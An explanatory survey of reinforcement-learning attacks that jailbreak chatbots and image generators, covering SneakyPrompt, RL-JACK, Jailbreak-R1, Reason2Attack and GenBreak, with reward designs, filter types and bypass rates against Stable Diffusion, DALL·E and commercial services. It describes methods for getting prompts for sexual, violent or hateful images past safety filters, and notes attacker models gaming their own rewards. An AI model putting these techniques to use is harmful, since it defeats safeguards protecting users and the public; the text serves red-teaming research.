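# Reinforcement-learning jailbreak attacks on multimodal and video generation models

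## Jailbreaks, safety filters and attackers trained by reinforcement learning

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model produce content its safeguards are meant to prevent. The best-known jailbreaks are text prompts that people wrote by hand and shared online. Since 2022, researchers have also built programs that find jailbreaks by trial and error. Such a program sends an attempt to the model under attack, called the target model, receives a score for the result, called the reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This branch of machine learning is called reinforcement learning. The model or small network that produces or selects the attempts is called the attacker model.

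University groups and AI companies publish this work as a form of red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures before other people do. Human testers are slow and expensive, while an attacker model can generate hundreds of thousands of attempts. The first attacker models targeted text-only chatbots. From 2023, researchers applied the method to image generators, and later to models that take images, speech or video as input and models that generate sound or video.

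### Models that read media and models that make media

Some target models answer in text but accept other media as part of the prompt. Vision-language models accept images, and other models accept speech or video. A successful attack on such a model produces a harmful written answer. The main safeguard is usually the model's own training. *RL-JACK* (Chen, Nie et al., 2024), which presents an attack on text models, describes the usual procedure, in which developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests by itself. Image input gives the attacker another channel, which this training may cover less well than typed text.

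Other target models generate media. They include text-to-image, text-to-video and image-to-video models, and the harmful content is in the picture, clip or sound they produce. A basic image generator cannot refuse a request, so it tries to depict any description it receives. Operators therefore add safety filters, which check the prompt, the output or both and block disallowed content.

The division is not strict. Companies also put filters around chatbots, and some put a language model that can refuse requests in front of a generator. An image-to-video model also takes an image as input, but it belongs with the generators because its safeguards are meant to control the video it produces.

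### Where a filter can act

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) introduced *SneakyPrompt*, an early reinforcement-learning attack on image generators. They found no existing classification of safety filters, so they drew up their own. They also set up a filter that blocked cats and dogs, which let them give inoffensive examples of prompts that slip past a filter. A cat can stand in for forbidden content here too.

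A text filter can block a prompt before the image generator produces an image. The simplest filter checks the prompt's words against a list of forbidden words. A more elaborate one converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and blocks any prompt within a set distance of a forbidden word. If "cat" is forbidden, this filter can also block a prompt for a kitten, even if "kitten" isn't on the list.

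If the prompt passes, the generator produces an image. Most image generators of this period are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the embedding of the prompt. An output filter then checks the finished image. The filter is typically a classifier trained on labelled images and does not use the prompt, so a filter that blocks cats rejects an image containing one even if the prompt never mentions a cat.

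A combined filter uses representations of both text and image. In 2023, the open-source Stable Diffusion had one that computed an embedding of the finished image and measured its cosine similarity to stored text embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The filter blocked the image if it was too similar to any of the concepts. The only text it used was the list of concepts, so it did not check the user's prompt.

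When a filter blocks a request, the user gets a notice or a black image. An attacker with black-box access, who sees the target's inputs and outputs but not its weights or gradients, learns nothing more from the blocked request.

Yang and colleagues describe geometrically why filters fail. A filter draws a boundary through the space of embeddings, with allowed prompts on one side and blocked prompts on the other. A small ball of prompts with nearly the same meaning surrounds any forbidden request. If the boundary cuts through the ball, some prompts with the forbidden meaning lie on the allowed side, and the attack searches for one of them. This intuition explains why a filter can block every obvious wording of a request and still allow others, though it proves nothing about a particular filter.

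### What counts as a successful attempt

Getting past the filter is only part of the task. For a goal *g*, an attempt *a* and the output *y* that the target returns, a general attack objective has three terms:

score = w₁ · pass(*a*, *y*) + w₂ · harm(*y*) + w₃ · meaning(*g*, *y*)

- pass(*a*, *y*) is 1 if the filters let the attempt and its output through, or if a chatbot does not refuse, and 0 otherwise;
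- harm(*y*) is the verdict of a judge, a classifier or model that decides whether an output is harmful;
- meaning(*g*, *y*) measures how close the output is to what the attacker asked for.

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the importance of each term.

A useless attempt can satisfy any one of these terms. For example, a request for a bowl of fruit passes every filter. Harmful output satisfies the harm term even if it has nothing to do with the goal. Chen and colleagues count as a failure a case in which a question about breaking into one kind of computer system received general advice about another. The meaning term rewards a faithful picture of the goal, or a reply on the right subject, even when the reply contains nothing harmful. They also count as a failure a case in which the target was asked about an app that encourages dangerous driving and explained how to build one that promotes healthy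 living. That attempt had passed because the model did not refuse.

Yang and colleagues address the same concern in their definition of a successful prompt, which must get past the filter and produce an image resembling the one the blocked prompt would have produced. They argue that older methods for fooling text classifiers do poorly against image generators because changing the forbidden word gets the prompt past the filter but also removes the forbidden content from the image.

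A designer also has to decide how to combine the terms. Adding them with equal weights gives two thirds of the maximum score to an attempt that gets full marks on two terms and zero on the third, and the attacker may learn to produce such attempts. Multiplying the terms prevents this, because a zero on any term makes the whole score zero. However, most attempts then score zero, which makes learning harder.

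### How the attacker model learns

Reinforcement learning treats the attack as a loop of states, actions and rewards. The state is the information the attacker model has when it chooses an action. An action can be a word, a strategy, an image description or a speaking style. The policy is the model's rule for choosing an action in a given state, and training adjusts this rule. The reward is a number that measures how good an attempt was.

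In RL-JACK, the state is the current version of the prompt and the action is a choice among ten known jailbreak strategies. A separate helper model uses the chosen strategy to write a new prompt, the target model answers it, and the system computes a reward from the answer. The new prompt becomes the next state. After a few rounds, the attempt has either succeeded or failed, and the attacker moves on to another question.

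A raw reward is hard to interpret because a score of 0.4 is good for a difficult goal but poor for an easy one. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is the reward minus an estimate of the expected reward. They make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. The two common algorithms in this field, PPO and GRPO, differ mainly in how they calculate this estimate.

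*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the value function, to estimate the reward from each state. PPO also limits how much each step changes the policy. It divides the probability of an action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, the algorithm gives no further credit for moving it farther out. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was 0.82 with the best setting of the limit and −0.39 without any limit.

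Attackers that are language models are usually also trained with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the attacker's choice of words drifts far from that of the model it started as. This keeps the prompts readable and discourages the attacker from repeating one phrase.

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, does without the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced it to save memory and computation, since the value function is often about as large as the policy itself. The attacker makes several attempts at the same goal, and GRPO scores each one against the others:

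advantage = (reward − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

With four attempts per goal, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no signal |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.11 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.13 | 0.115 | 0.011 | −1.34, 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 |

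In the top row, one attempt succeeded, and the update strongly shifts the attacker towards it. When all four fail, no attempt is better than the others, so the attacker learns nothing from the four queries. This sparse-reward problem matters a great deal for jailbreaks because a well-defended target refuses nearly everything at the start of training.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a formula for how often a group of attempts provides no training signal because all of them succeed or all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, this happens to a group of *G* attempts with probability *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. An attacker that succeeds once in a hundred attempts and works in groups of eight gets no signal from 92% of its groups. The figure is 66% at one success in twenty and below 1% at even odds. Larger groups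 help but require more attempts. At one success in twenty, Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 69 attempts to obtain 95% of the signal that a very large group would give.

Developers face the same difficulty when they use GRPO to make models safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that a model learned nothing from a training run on 30 prompts, and that the researchers then enlarged the set to 1,000. They attribute the failure to groups of responses with identical rewards, which produce no reward-driven update even if every response is unsafe. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because they did not report how many groups had identical rewards.

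Graded rewards are one remedy. In the third row of the table, no attempt fully succeeds, but the rewards still show which came closest. The last row shows a drawback: GRPO divides out the scale of the rewards, so differences of one or two hundredths change the policy just as much as differences ten times larger. If those small differences are noise in the judge's scores, the attacker is trained to fit that noise.

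### Four years of attacks on text models

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set the pattern at DeepMind. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker was another copy of Gopher. The action was a whole question to open a conversation. The reward rose with a classifier's confidence that the chatbot's reply was offensive, so of the three terms in the general objective only harm was present. Any offensive reply would do, whatever its subject. (The training algorithm was A2C, an older relative of PPO.)

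Before any training, the attacker generated half a million questions, which drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty raised that rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions in that test contained the same word, because the reward encouraged the attacker to repeat a pattern that worked. A stronger penalty produced more varied questions but fewer offensive replies.

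*No Offense Taken* (2023), a smaller experiment using the same approach, trained attackers with PPO and found that improvement depended heavily on their initial success rate. Reinforcement learning raised the rate at which one attacker drew offensive replies from 42% to 69%, but raised another's only from 3.7% to 4.2%. This is a single experiment, but the result is what we would expect from the sparse-reward problem.

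Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, tried to make the attacker repeat itself less. They kept the action the same but changed the reward, adding credit for prompts that differed from all earlier ones in wording and in meaning, and a bonus for randomness. A prompt is no longer novel once the attacker has used it, so the attacker has to keep finding new ones. In their tests, the randomness bonus alone added little variety, and most of the gain came from the novelty terms. Their attacker had only 137 million parameters, yet it found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from LLaMA2-7b-chat, whose developers had reported no toxic replies on a standard test.

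That number should be read with care because a classifier decided which replies were toxic. In one published example, the target politely replies that becoming a doctor is not a realistic option for a language model. The classifier gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic, and few readers would agree. An attacker trained on a classifier's scores will find the classifier's mistakes as well as the target's, and novelty rewards widen its search.

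RL-JACK changed both the action and the reward. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker choosing ten words from a vocabulary of 60,000 has 60,000¹⁰ possible prompts, or about 6 × 10⁴⁷, nearly all of them useless. When they tried this design, training failed. RL-JACK's attacker instead chooses from ten strategies, which a small network can learn to do, but it can't discover strategies outside that list.

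Chen and colleagues first obtained a reference answer to each harmful question from a model without safety training. The reward was the cosine similarity between the target's reply and this reference. Refusals and off-topic answers score low, while partial answers get partial credit. This single score is a proxy for all three terms of the objective, but an imperfect one, since a reply can resemble the reference without being useful. They trained with PPO and report better overall results than five other attacks on six models. They also report transfer, meaning success on a model that the attack was not trained against.

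*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) handles the meaning term differently. A language model first wrote a long list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for checking whether an attack had achieved it. For unsafe content, the success reward averaged the score from that question with the score from a general moderation model. An attack that triggers the moderation model but misses its goal can therefore receive up to half the success reward. The attacker also made several attempts in succession and received more reward for tactics unlike its earlier ones.

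*Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to the problem. The attacker writes a plan before the prompt, so the action now includes some reasoning. Training has three stages, and in the first the attacker imitates existing jailbreaks. In the second, it earns rewards for prompts that stay true to the goal and differ from the others in their group, whether or not they work. In the third, the reward also depends on the judge's verdict on the target's reply, and an attempt that the judge rejects earns nothing, however original it is.

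A strict reward like this is prone to the sparse-reward problem. Guo and colleagues write that GRPO's group comparison addresses it, but the arithmetic above shows that the attacker learns nothing from a group of failures under GRPO either. Their other measure seems to be what helped. They weakened copies of the target by training them on harmful examples, then trained the attacker against the weakest copy first. When they skipped this and trained against the intact target, the reward did not rise steadily.

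On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the finished attacker had an average attack success rate (the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful) of about 65% across eight models. The best competing method reached 52%. The attacker's results ranged from 36% on Claude 3.5 to almost 90% on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Guo and colleagues drew some of their training goals from HarmBench, so part of the advantage may come from the attacker's familiarity with the benchmark. The tests also included no model newer than Gemini 2.0. Guo and colleagues report that safety classifiers easily detect the prompts, so the results apply to models that refuse by themselves and are weak evidence of how the attack would perform against a system with a good filter.

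### What changes with the medium

The loop of attempt, reward and adjustment is the same for images, sound and video as for text, but the target's outputs and the judge are different. GRPO makes the type of output matter more because it needs a group of attempts for each goal. With groups of eight, one pass over 1,000 goals takes 8,000 outputs from the target. These are short texts for a chatbot, pictures for an image generator and clips for a video model. Image services often charge by the query, and a clip is far more expensive than a picture. The judge must also be able to process pictures or clips, which a text classifier cannot do.

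| Target model | Action | Cost per attempt | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot | A word, a whole prompt or a strategy | One text reply | Reads the reply |
| Vision-language model | An image or image description, with or without text | Making or editing an image, plus one text reply | Reads the reply, and may need the image to understand the question |
| Model that listens to speech | Words and a speaking style | Producing the speech, plus one reply | Reads the reply or a transcript of it |
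| Text-to-image model | A word or a whole prompt | One generated image | Looks at the image and compares it with the original request |
| Sound generator | A description or a script | One generated recording | Listens to the recording or reads a transcript |
| Text-to-video or image-to-video model | A prompt, a starting image or both | One generated clip | Looks at many frames, their order and sometimes the soundtrack |

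## 2023–2024: the first reinforcement-learning attack on image generators

SneakyPrompt, which Yang and colleagues released in May 2023, used reinforcement learning to bypass the safety filters of image generators. Until then, people had mostly bypassed such filters by hand. When Yang and colleagues tested prompts from the closest earlier work, by Rando and colleagues, a third passed Stable Diffusion's filter and none passed the filter of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's commercial image generator.

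### What the attacker can see and change

The attacker has black-box access to an online generator and usually pays for each query. A text encoder on the attacker's own computer turns prompts into embeddings at no charge. This encoder can differ from the one inside the generator. Against Stable Diffusion, the attack passed the filter every time with both the generator's own encoder and a different one, using about the same number of queries.

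Each search starts from a target prompt, a forbidden request that the filter blocks. The program replaces the words most likely to have caused the block with strings of tokens (the words and word fragments in an encoder's vocabulary) and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. Most of the replacement strings are not real words. An action is one complete choice of replacement tokens, and the state is the resulting prompt. The policy is a small neural network that chooses the tokens one after another.

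Yang and colleagues wanted the search to pass the filter and keep the target prompt's meaning with as few paid queries as possible.

### The reward

Yang and colleagues define the reward in two parts:

- if the filter lets the attempt through, the reward is the similarity between the image and the target prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- if the filter blocks the attempt, the reward is a small penalty, which grows from almost nothing to −0.1 as the query budget runs out.

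The similarity score compares an embedding of the new image with an embedding of the target prompt's text. Comparing the new image with the one the target prompt would have produced might be more direct, but the filter blocks that image.

This reward covers the pass and meaning terms of the general objective but has no harm term. A faithful picture of a forbidden request is harmful, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the picture is faithful, because the score measures similarity to the whole prompt. A picture with the right people in the right room might score well even if the forbidden element is mostly missing. The same score, with a threshold, is also used to judge whether the image has kept the meaning, so the test of success would miss any errors that the attacker's training signal misses.

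The update rule is simpler than PPO's. It changes the probability of the chosen tokens in proportion to the reward, without subtracting an estimate of the expected reward. Blocked attempts therefore still change the policy, whereas GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical failures. But the penalty is uninformative about how close an attempt came, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt at the same point in the search receive the same penalty.

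### Results on seven filters

Yang and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 200 prompts for sexual, violent or disturbing images, and 100 harmless prompts about dogs and cats. They attacked Stable Diffusion 1.4 behind six different filters, and DALL·E 2 behind OpenAI's built-in filter. They then resubmitted the successful prompts to see whether they still worked. Stable Diffusion starts each image from new random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

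| Target and filter | Bypass rate, first use | Bypass rate, re-use | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, its own combined filter | 100% | 69% | 9.5 |
| Stable Diffusion, keyword list | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Stable Diffusion, text classifier | 79% | 100% | 19.7 |
| Stable Diffusion, image classifier | 100% | 72% | 17.2 |
| Stable Diffusion, classifier on image embeddings | 100% | 70% | 22.3 |
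| Stable Diffusion, dog and cat classifier | 99% | 59% | 17.3 |
| DALL·E 2, undisclosed filter | 57% | 100% | 24.5 |

Yang and colleagues define the bypass rate as the number of successful prompts divided by the total number of queries. A search that takes nine or ten queries to find one successful prompt could not reach 100% under that definition, so the figures for first use more likely give the share of target prompts for which the search succeeded. An attacker who sent only one attempt per prompt would succeed less often.

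DALL·E 2 had the lowest bypass rate and took the most queries. Yang and colleagues state that no earlier method had passed its filter. Every prompt that worked once on DALL·E 2 also worked again when reused. With Stable Diffusion, this happened only when the filter checked text, because the prompt stays the same on each use while the generated image changes. This suggests that DALL·E 2's filter also blocked prompts mostly by their text, although Yang and colleagues did not know its design.

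It is less clear how much forbidden content the DALL·E 2 images contained. Yang and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images are more alike. The distance from a collection of real sensitive images was 187 for the DALL·E 2 images on first use and 243 on re-use. It was 113 for unfiltered Stable Diffusion images made from the target prompts and 299 for pictures of cats and dogs. Some of the gap between the DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion scores may come from differences between the two generators, and small sets of images also inflate the measure. Even so, a 100% bypass rate on re-use does not mean the images fully matched the original requests.

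Most of the successful prompts passed the filters narrowly. Yang and colleagues put the filters' scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as sensitive. Stable Diffusion's filter gave the target prompts an average of 0.546 and the successful prompts 0.441. The text classifier's average fell from 0.976 to 0.482. This fits the geometric account, in which the attack searches for a point just across the filter's boundary. A stricter threshold might have stopped many of these prompts, but it would also have blocked more harmless ones, and the attacker could have searched again.

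Yang and colleagues also conclude that larger filters are more robust, because the text classifier was the largest and had the lowest bypass rate on Stable Diffusion. The evidence for this is thin, since the smallest trained filter, a classifier on image embeddings, took the most queries to bypass. It had about 216,000 parameters, compared with the text classifier's 67 million.

### Learned search and simpler searches

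Yang and colleagues compared the learned policy with three searches that do not learn. Brute force picks replacement tokens at random. Greedy search builds the replacement one token at a time, each time adding the token that brings the prompt's embedding closest to the target prompt's. Beam search does the same but keeps several candidates at once. All four attacked Stable Diffusion's own filter.

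| Search | Bypass rate, first use | Bypass rate, re-use | Average queries | FID from unfiltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 100% | 69% | 9.5 | 108 |
| Brute force | 100% | 61% | 1,094 | 128 |
| Beam search | 87% | 46% | 405 | 133 |
| Greedy search | 78% | 37% | 189 | 138 |

The learned search used less than a hundredth as many queries as brute force, and its images were closer to the originals. Greedy and beam search are limited because they choose tokens only for closeness in meaning, and a prompt very close to a forbidden one is also likely to produce an image that the filter blocks.

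Learning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The policy starts from random weights for every prompt, and on this filter it had fewer than ten attempts on average to learn from, while the search space for one replaced word held about 25 trillion combinations. Against the keyword list, it averaged 2.3 queries, which left almost no room for learning. The learned search also had special rules for widening after repeated blocks and for stopping early with the best image so far. Yang and colleagues credit both early stopping and the learned policy for the low number of queries.

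Comparing the trained policy with a random policy under the same rules would separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues later ran this kind of test on RL-JACK, their attack on text models. When they replaced the trained policy with random choices among the same strategies, the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 90% to 2%. This drop is much stronger evidence that learning helps than a comparison with brute force would be.

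One variant of SneakyPrompt further reduced the number of paid queries by calculating the reward from the text alone, on the attacker's own computer, and querying the generator only when a prompt looked promising. The average fell from 9.5 queries to 2.2 and the bypass rate stayed at 96%, but the FID rose from 108 to 149. Calculating the reward from the generated images evidently helped the attacker preserve their content.

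### A new policy for every prompt

SneakyPrompt trains a separate policy for every harmful query, as its published algorithm shows. Chen and colleagues object that this limits its scalability. RL-JACK instead trains one policy on a set of questions and applies it unchanged to new ones.

At 9.5 queries per prompt, 1,000 forbidden requests would take about 9,500 queries, close to the limit of 10,000 that Chen and colleagues set for training and testing their own attack. The comparison is loose because the targets differ, but it shows that starting a new search for each prompt can be practical when each search is short.

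A greater limitation is that SneakyPrompt discards what its policy learns about a filter after each prompt, so later searches are no easier than earlier ones. An attacker can reuse finished prompts but has no general policy to apply to new requests or to another generator. SneakyPrompt is therefore closer to a search that learns a little as it runs than to a trained attacker model.

### Token changes on text models and image generators

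Chen and colleagues also argue that changing individual tokens is unsuitable for jailbreaking because the number of possible prompts is enormous and each change alters the prompt only slightly. In their experiment, a policy that added tokens to harmful questions had a success rate of 0% on both Vicuna-7B and Llama2-70B, while RL-JACK reached 90% and 63%. The token-level policy also had a cruder reward, which only checked the reply for typical refusal phrases. But with that same reward, a policy that chose among strategies still reached 70% and 40%, so most of the failure came from the token-level actions.

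Chen and colleagues tested no image generator, and their objection to token changes is weaker there. A few odd tokens rarely change the sense of a question enough to get an answer from a chatbot trained to refuse. With a basic image generator, the attacker only needs a string that the filter allows and that the generator still turns into the right picture. Most of the original sentence stays in place, which keeps the search far smaller than in Chen and colleagues' ten-word example. Images also pass the filter often enough to provide a graded reward. SneakyPrompt's results on Stable Diffusion are evidence that token changes can work against image generators.

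In later work on image generators, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *PLA* that word substitution searches too small a space and therefore does worse than training with gradients. This is compatible with the complaint that the space is too large. There are trillions of possible replacements, but they are all variations on one idea, because replacing a word does not let the attacker describe the scene differently or approach the subject indirectly.

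Yang and colleagues also pointed out that a filter could stop many of the invented strings by rejecting any word that is missing from a dictionary. They knew of no existing filter that did this, and they expected that a later attack could get around the check by searching only for meaningful words.

### The 2025 re-test

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested SneakyPrompt alongside four other attacks. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same generator as in 2023, with 700 prompts spread evenly over 14 kinds of risky content. They measured the risk ratio, the share of prompts for which at least one of two images contained the risky elements that people had listed for that prompt. A vision-language model judged the images, and it agreed with human labels on about 92% of risky images.

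*MMA-Diffusion* (2024) introduced MMA, a competing attack that also invents strings of tokens. Instead of using reinforcement learning, MMA adjusts the strings until their embedding matches that of the forbidden request. MJA, another competing attack, uses language models to rewrite the request as a metaphor.

| Filter | No attack | SneakyPrompt | MMA | MJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
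| Text classifier | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Image classifier for other content | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| All four together | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Against an image generator with a keyword filter, SneakyPrompt had a risk ratio of 0.17 and MMA had 0.64. MMA's result shows that invented strings can work very well against such a filter, so SneakyPrompt's low score does not mean that token changes fail in general.

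The order reverses with the text classifier, where SneakyPrompt reached 0.40 and MMA 0.23, barely above the 0.19 for the unaltered prompts. Zhang and colleagues explain that MMA removes the forbidden words but preserves their meaning in the embedding, so a classifier that works on meaning can detect it. SneakyPrompt adjusts to whichever filter it faces, which may be why it did better here. Scores also need to be compared with a baseline, because SneakyPrompt's highest, 0.71, was against a filter that already let through 0.67 without any attack.

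The contrast with 2023 is largest for keyword filters, against which Yang and colleagues had reported a bypass rate of 100%. The re-test used different prompts, a different list of forbidden words and a different test of success, all of which may have contributed to the fall to 0.17. Zhang and colleagues wrote a broader keyword list to match their prompts, and their judge checked for specific risky elements, whereas Yang and colleagues had measured similarity to the whole prompt. The new test of success would most lower the scores of attacks that get past the filter but lose the forbidden element. The re-test does not separate the effects of these changes. Improvements in image models cannot explain the fall, because the generator was the same. New kinds of content, such as company logos and political figures, are not the main reason either, because SneakyPrompt scored below its average on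 explicit sexual content (0.10) and on the two kinds of violence (between 0.02 and 0.04).

An old success rate therefore describes an attack tested against one filter, with one set of prompts and one judge. A low score in a re-test does not show that the filter is safe, since MMA passed the same keyword list far more often. The keyword result was also not a good reason to discard SneakyPrompt, which had a higher risk ratio than MMA with all four filters in place, though MJA's was almost three times as high.

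## 2025–2026: language models trained to write prompts against image generators

SneakyPrompt starts a new search for every forbidden request. From 2025, researchers also trained language models on many requests, so that the models could write a prompt for a new request without a new search. Each action in this training is a whole prompt in ordinary language rather than a few replacement words.

This approach makes most of its queries during training. In *Reason2Attack*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker model on 2,490 forbidden requests. At eight attempts per request, one training pass takes almost 20,000 queries. The trained attacker needed an average of 2.5 queries per request, compared with 26.6 for SneakyPrompt in the same test, so it saves as many queries as one training pass uses after about 830 requests. A search is therefore better for someone with a single request,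 while a trained attacker is better for a company that tests its filters against thousands. If the company trains on an open-source generator, it pays only for the computing.

### Rewards for results and for partial progress

Reason2Attack (March 2025) uses an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 without the usual refusals as its attacker. The model writes out its reasoning and then the prompt. It first learns this procedure through supervised training on 400 worked examples, each ending in a prompt that had already succeeded against an image generator. This stage gives the model no feedback from the generator or its filters. The second stage, reinforcement learning with GRPO, provides that feedback.

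A result reward gives credit only when a prompt passes the filters and produces a sensitive image. Zhang and colleagues expected few attempts to earn it, which is the sparse-reward problem, so they designed what they call a process reward. It is a weighted sum of three scores:

- length: 1 if the prompt is short enough for the generator to read in full, and 0 otherwise;
- stealth: 1 if the prompt gets past the filters and returns an image, and 0 otherwise;
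- effectiveness: 1 if the image is similar enough to the original request, and otherwise the similarity itself, which is then at most about a quarter of the full mark.

An attempt without any written reasoning receives no reward. The process reward here scores only the finished prompt and its image, whereas process rewards in research on mathematical reasoning usually score each step, so it is a graded outcome reward.

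The comparison used 400 new requests for sexual, violent, disturbing or illegal images. The target was Stable Diffusion 1.4, protected by a text classifier and an image classifier.

| Training | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 4.5 |
| Worked examples only | 74% | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only, result reward | 74% | 3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only, process reward | 87% | 2.6 |
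| Worked examples, then process reward | 90% | 2.5 |

(The published table labels the last row as using the result reward. This is probably a misprint, because the figures match those of the finished attacker.)

The process reward beat the result reward by 13 points, more than the choice of 400 test requests would explain. But Zhang and colleagues report only one result for each reward, so we don't know how much results vary between training runs. The gain was largest for sexual content, from 58% to 76%. The untrained attacker had been weakest there, which fits the sparse-reward explanation. Supervised training added only three points on top of the process reward, although on its own it was as useful as the result reward.

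The result reward was sparse. The untrained attacker succeeded on 49% of requests within six attempts. If all requests were equally difficult, a rough estimate is that about 11% of attempts would succeed and about 41% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. The actual share would be higher because requests vary in difficulty.

The process reward solves only part of this problem. If the filters block every prompt in a group and all the prompts are short enough, the rewards are still identical and GRPO learns nothing. The graded scores help when some attempts pass the filters but lose the forbidden content, because those attempts now rank above the blocked ones. But they also reward the attacker for harmless pictures, since the reward, like SneakyPrompt's, measures passing and similarity but not harm.

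The test of success was stricter than the reward in that a vision-language model had to judge the image as sensitive. But it was also lenient, because the attacker could send six prompts per request, each producing four images, and needed only one sensitive image that passed. With a single prompt, the success rate was about 60%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the prompts they had made for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on other generators. The success rate was 78% on Stable Diffusion 3 and 68% on DALL·E 3, OpenAI's successor to DALL·E 2, where the original requests succeeded 9% of the time. On Midjourney, another commercial generator, the rate rose from 50% with the original requests to 64%, and almost all of that gain came from sexual content. For violence, the original requests succeeded 72% of the time and the rewritten ones 73%.

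### Rewarding harm and evasion together

*GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) appeared in June 2025 and later at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. It addresses a weakness in earlier attackers, some of which produced very harmful images from prompts that any filter would catch, while others passed the filters but produced images that were hardly harmful. Its attacker is a language model with only 1 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues trained a separate one for each generator and each kind of content (nudity, violence and hate).

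As in Reason2Attack, supervised training comes first and GRPO second. The reward has more parts:

| Term | What earns credit |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | The average harm score that two or three image classifiers give the picture |
| Bypass | The same score again, if the prompt and the picture pass every filter |
| Clean | The same score again, if the prompt contains no word from a list of sensitive terms |
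| Diversity | Difference from recent prompts in wording and meaning, and from recent pictures in appearance |
| Readability | Nothing for normal text, and a penalty for gibberish or misused punctuation |

The bypass and clean terms each multiply harm by a yes-or-no check, so both are zero for a harmless picture. The toxicity term does not depend on the filters, so a harmful picture still gets some reward when they block it, which makes the reward less sparse.

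This design requires the attacker to see blocked pictures in order to score them, which a customer of a commercial service cannot do. Wang and colleagues could see them because they ran the generator themselves, and they list this requirement as a limitation.

The reward also has no term for how well the picture matches the original request. GenBreak's attacker gets an example prompt to work from, but any sufficiently harmful picture of the right kind counts as a success. This suits a developer who wants to find holes in a filter, but it is a weaker test of whether someone could obtain a particular forbidden picture.

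#### Diversity and gibberish

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained an attacker by the method of Perez and colleagues, which rewards only harm, and its prompts were also repetitive. In the hate category on Stable Diffusion 2.1, it passed the filters and produced a harmful picture 19% of the time. Its lexical diversity was 0.008, where 0 means identical wording, and every successful prompt contained a word from the list of sensitive terms. Against Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the same method succeeded 99% of the time in this category, compared with 95% for GenBreak, but its prompts were again almost identical. A developer would learn of only one weakness from thousands of such prompts, and could block them all with a keyword list.

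Diversity rewards counter this repetition. Hong and colleagues compared each new prompt with all earlier ones, but Wang and colleagues compare it only with recent ones, because an attacker that must differ from everything it has written will eventually have to abandon methods that work.

GenBreak uses a classifier to detect and penalise gibberish, because random characters are an easy way for the attacker to raise its diversity score. After long training, the attacker began to raise the score by overusing punctuation, which the classifier did not detect. Wang and colleagues then added fixed rules about punctuation.

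#### Results on open and commercial generators

On Stable Diffusion 2.1 with two text filters and an image filter, 61% of GenBreak's nudity prompts passed the filters and produced an image above the harm threshold, as did 90% of its violence prompts and 85% of its hate prompts. No other method exceeded 5% for nudity or violence, or 19% for hate.

Part of this gap comes from the set-up. The test used the same example prompts as the training, and the classifiers that supplied the reward also decided what counted as harmful. Unlike the competing reinforcement-learning attackers, GenBreak's attacker had imitated prompts that were already successful. GenBreak's average harm score in the hate category was 0.54, just above the threshold of 0.5, so a slightly stricter judge could change that result substantially.

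The transfer test is better evidence because training did not use the three commercial services' filters. Wang and colleagues sent 100 prompts per method and category, once each. They compared GenBreak with Hong and colleagues' curiosity-driven method, adapted to images, and with ART, which pairs a language model with a vision-language model.

| Service and content | GenBreak | Curiosity-driven | ART |
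|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.Ai, nudity | 70% | 0% | 6% |
| Leonardo.Ai, violence | 67% | 55% | 6% |
| Leonardo.Ai, hate | 65% | 38% | 1% |
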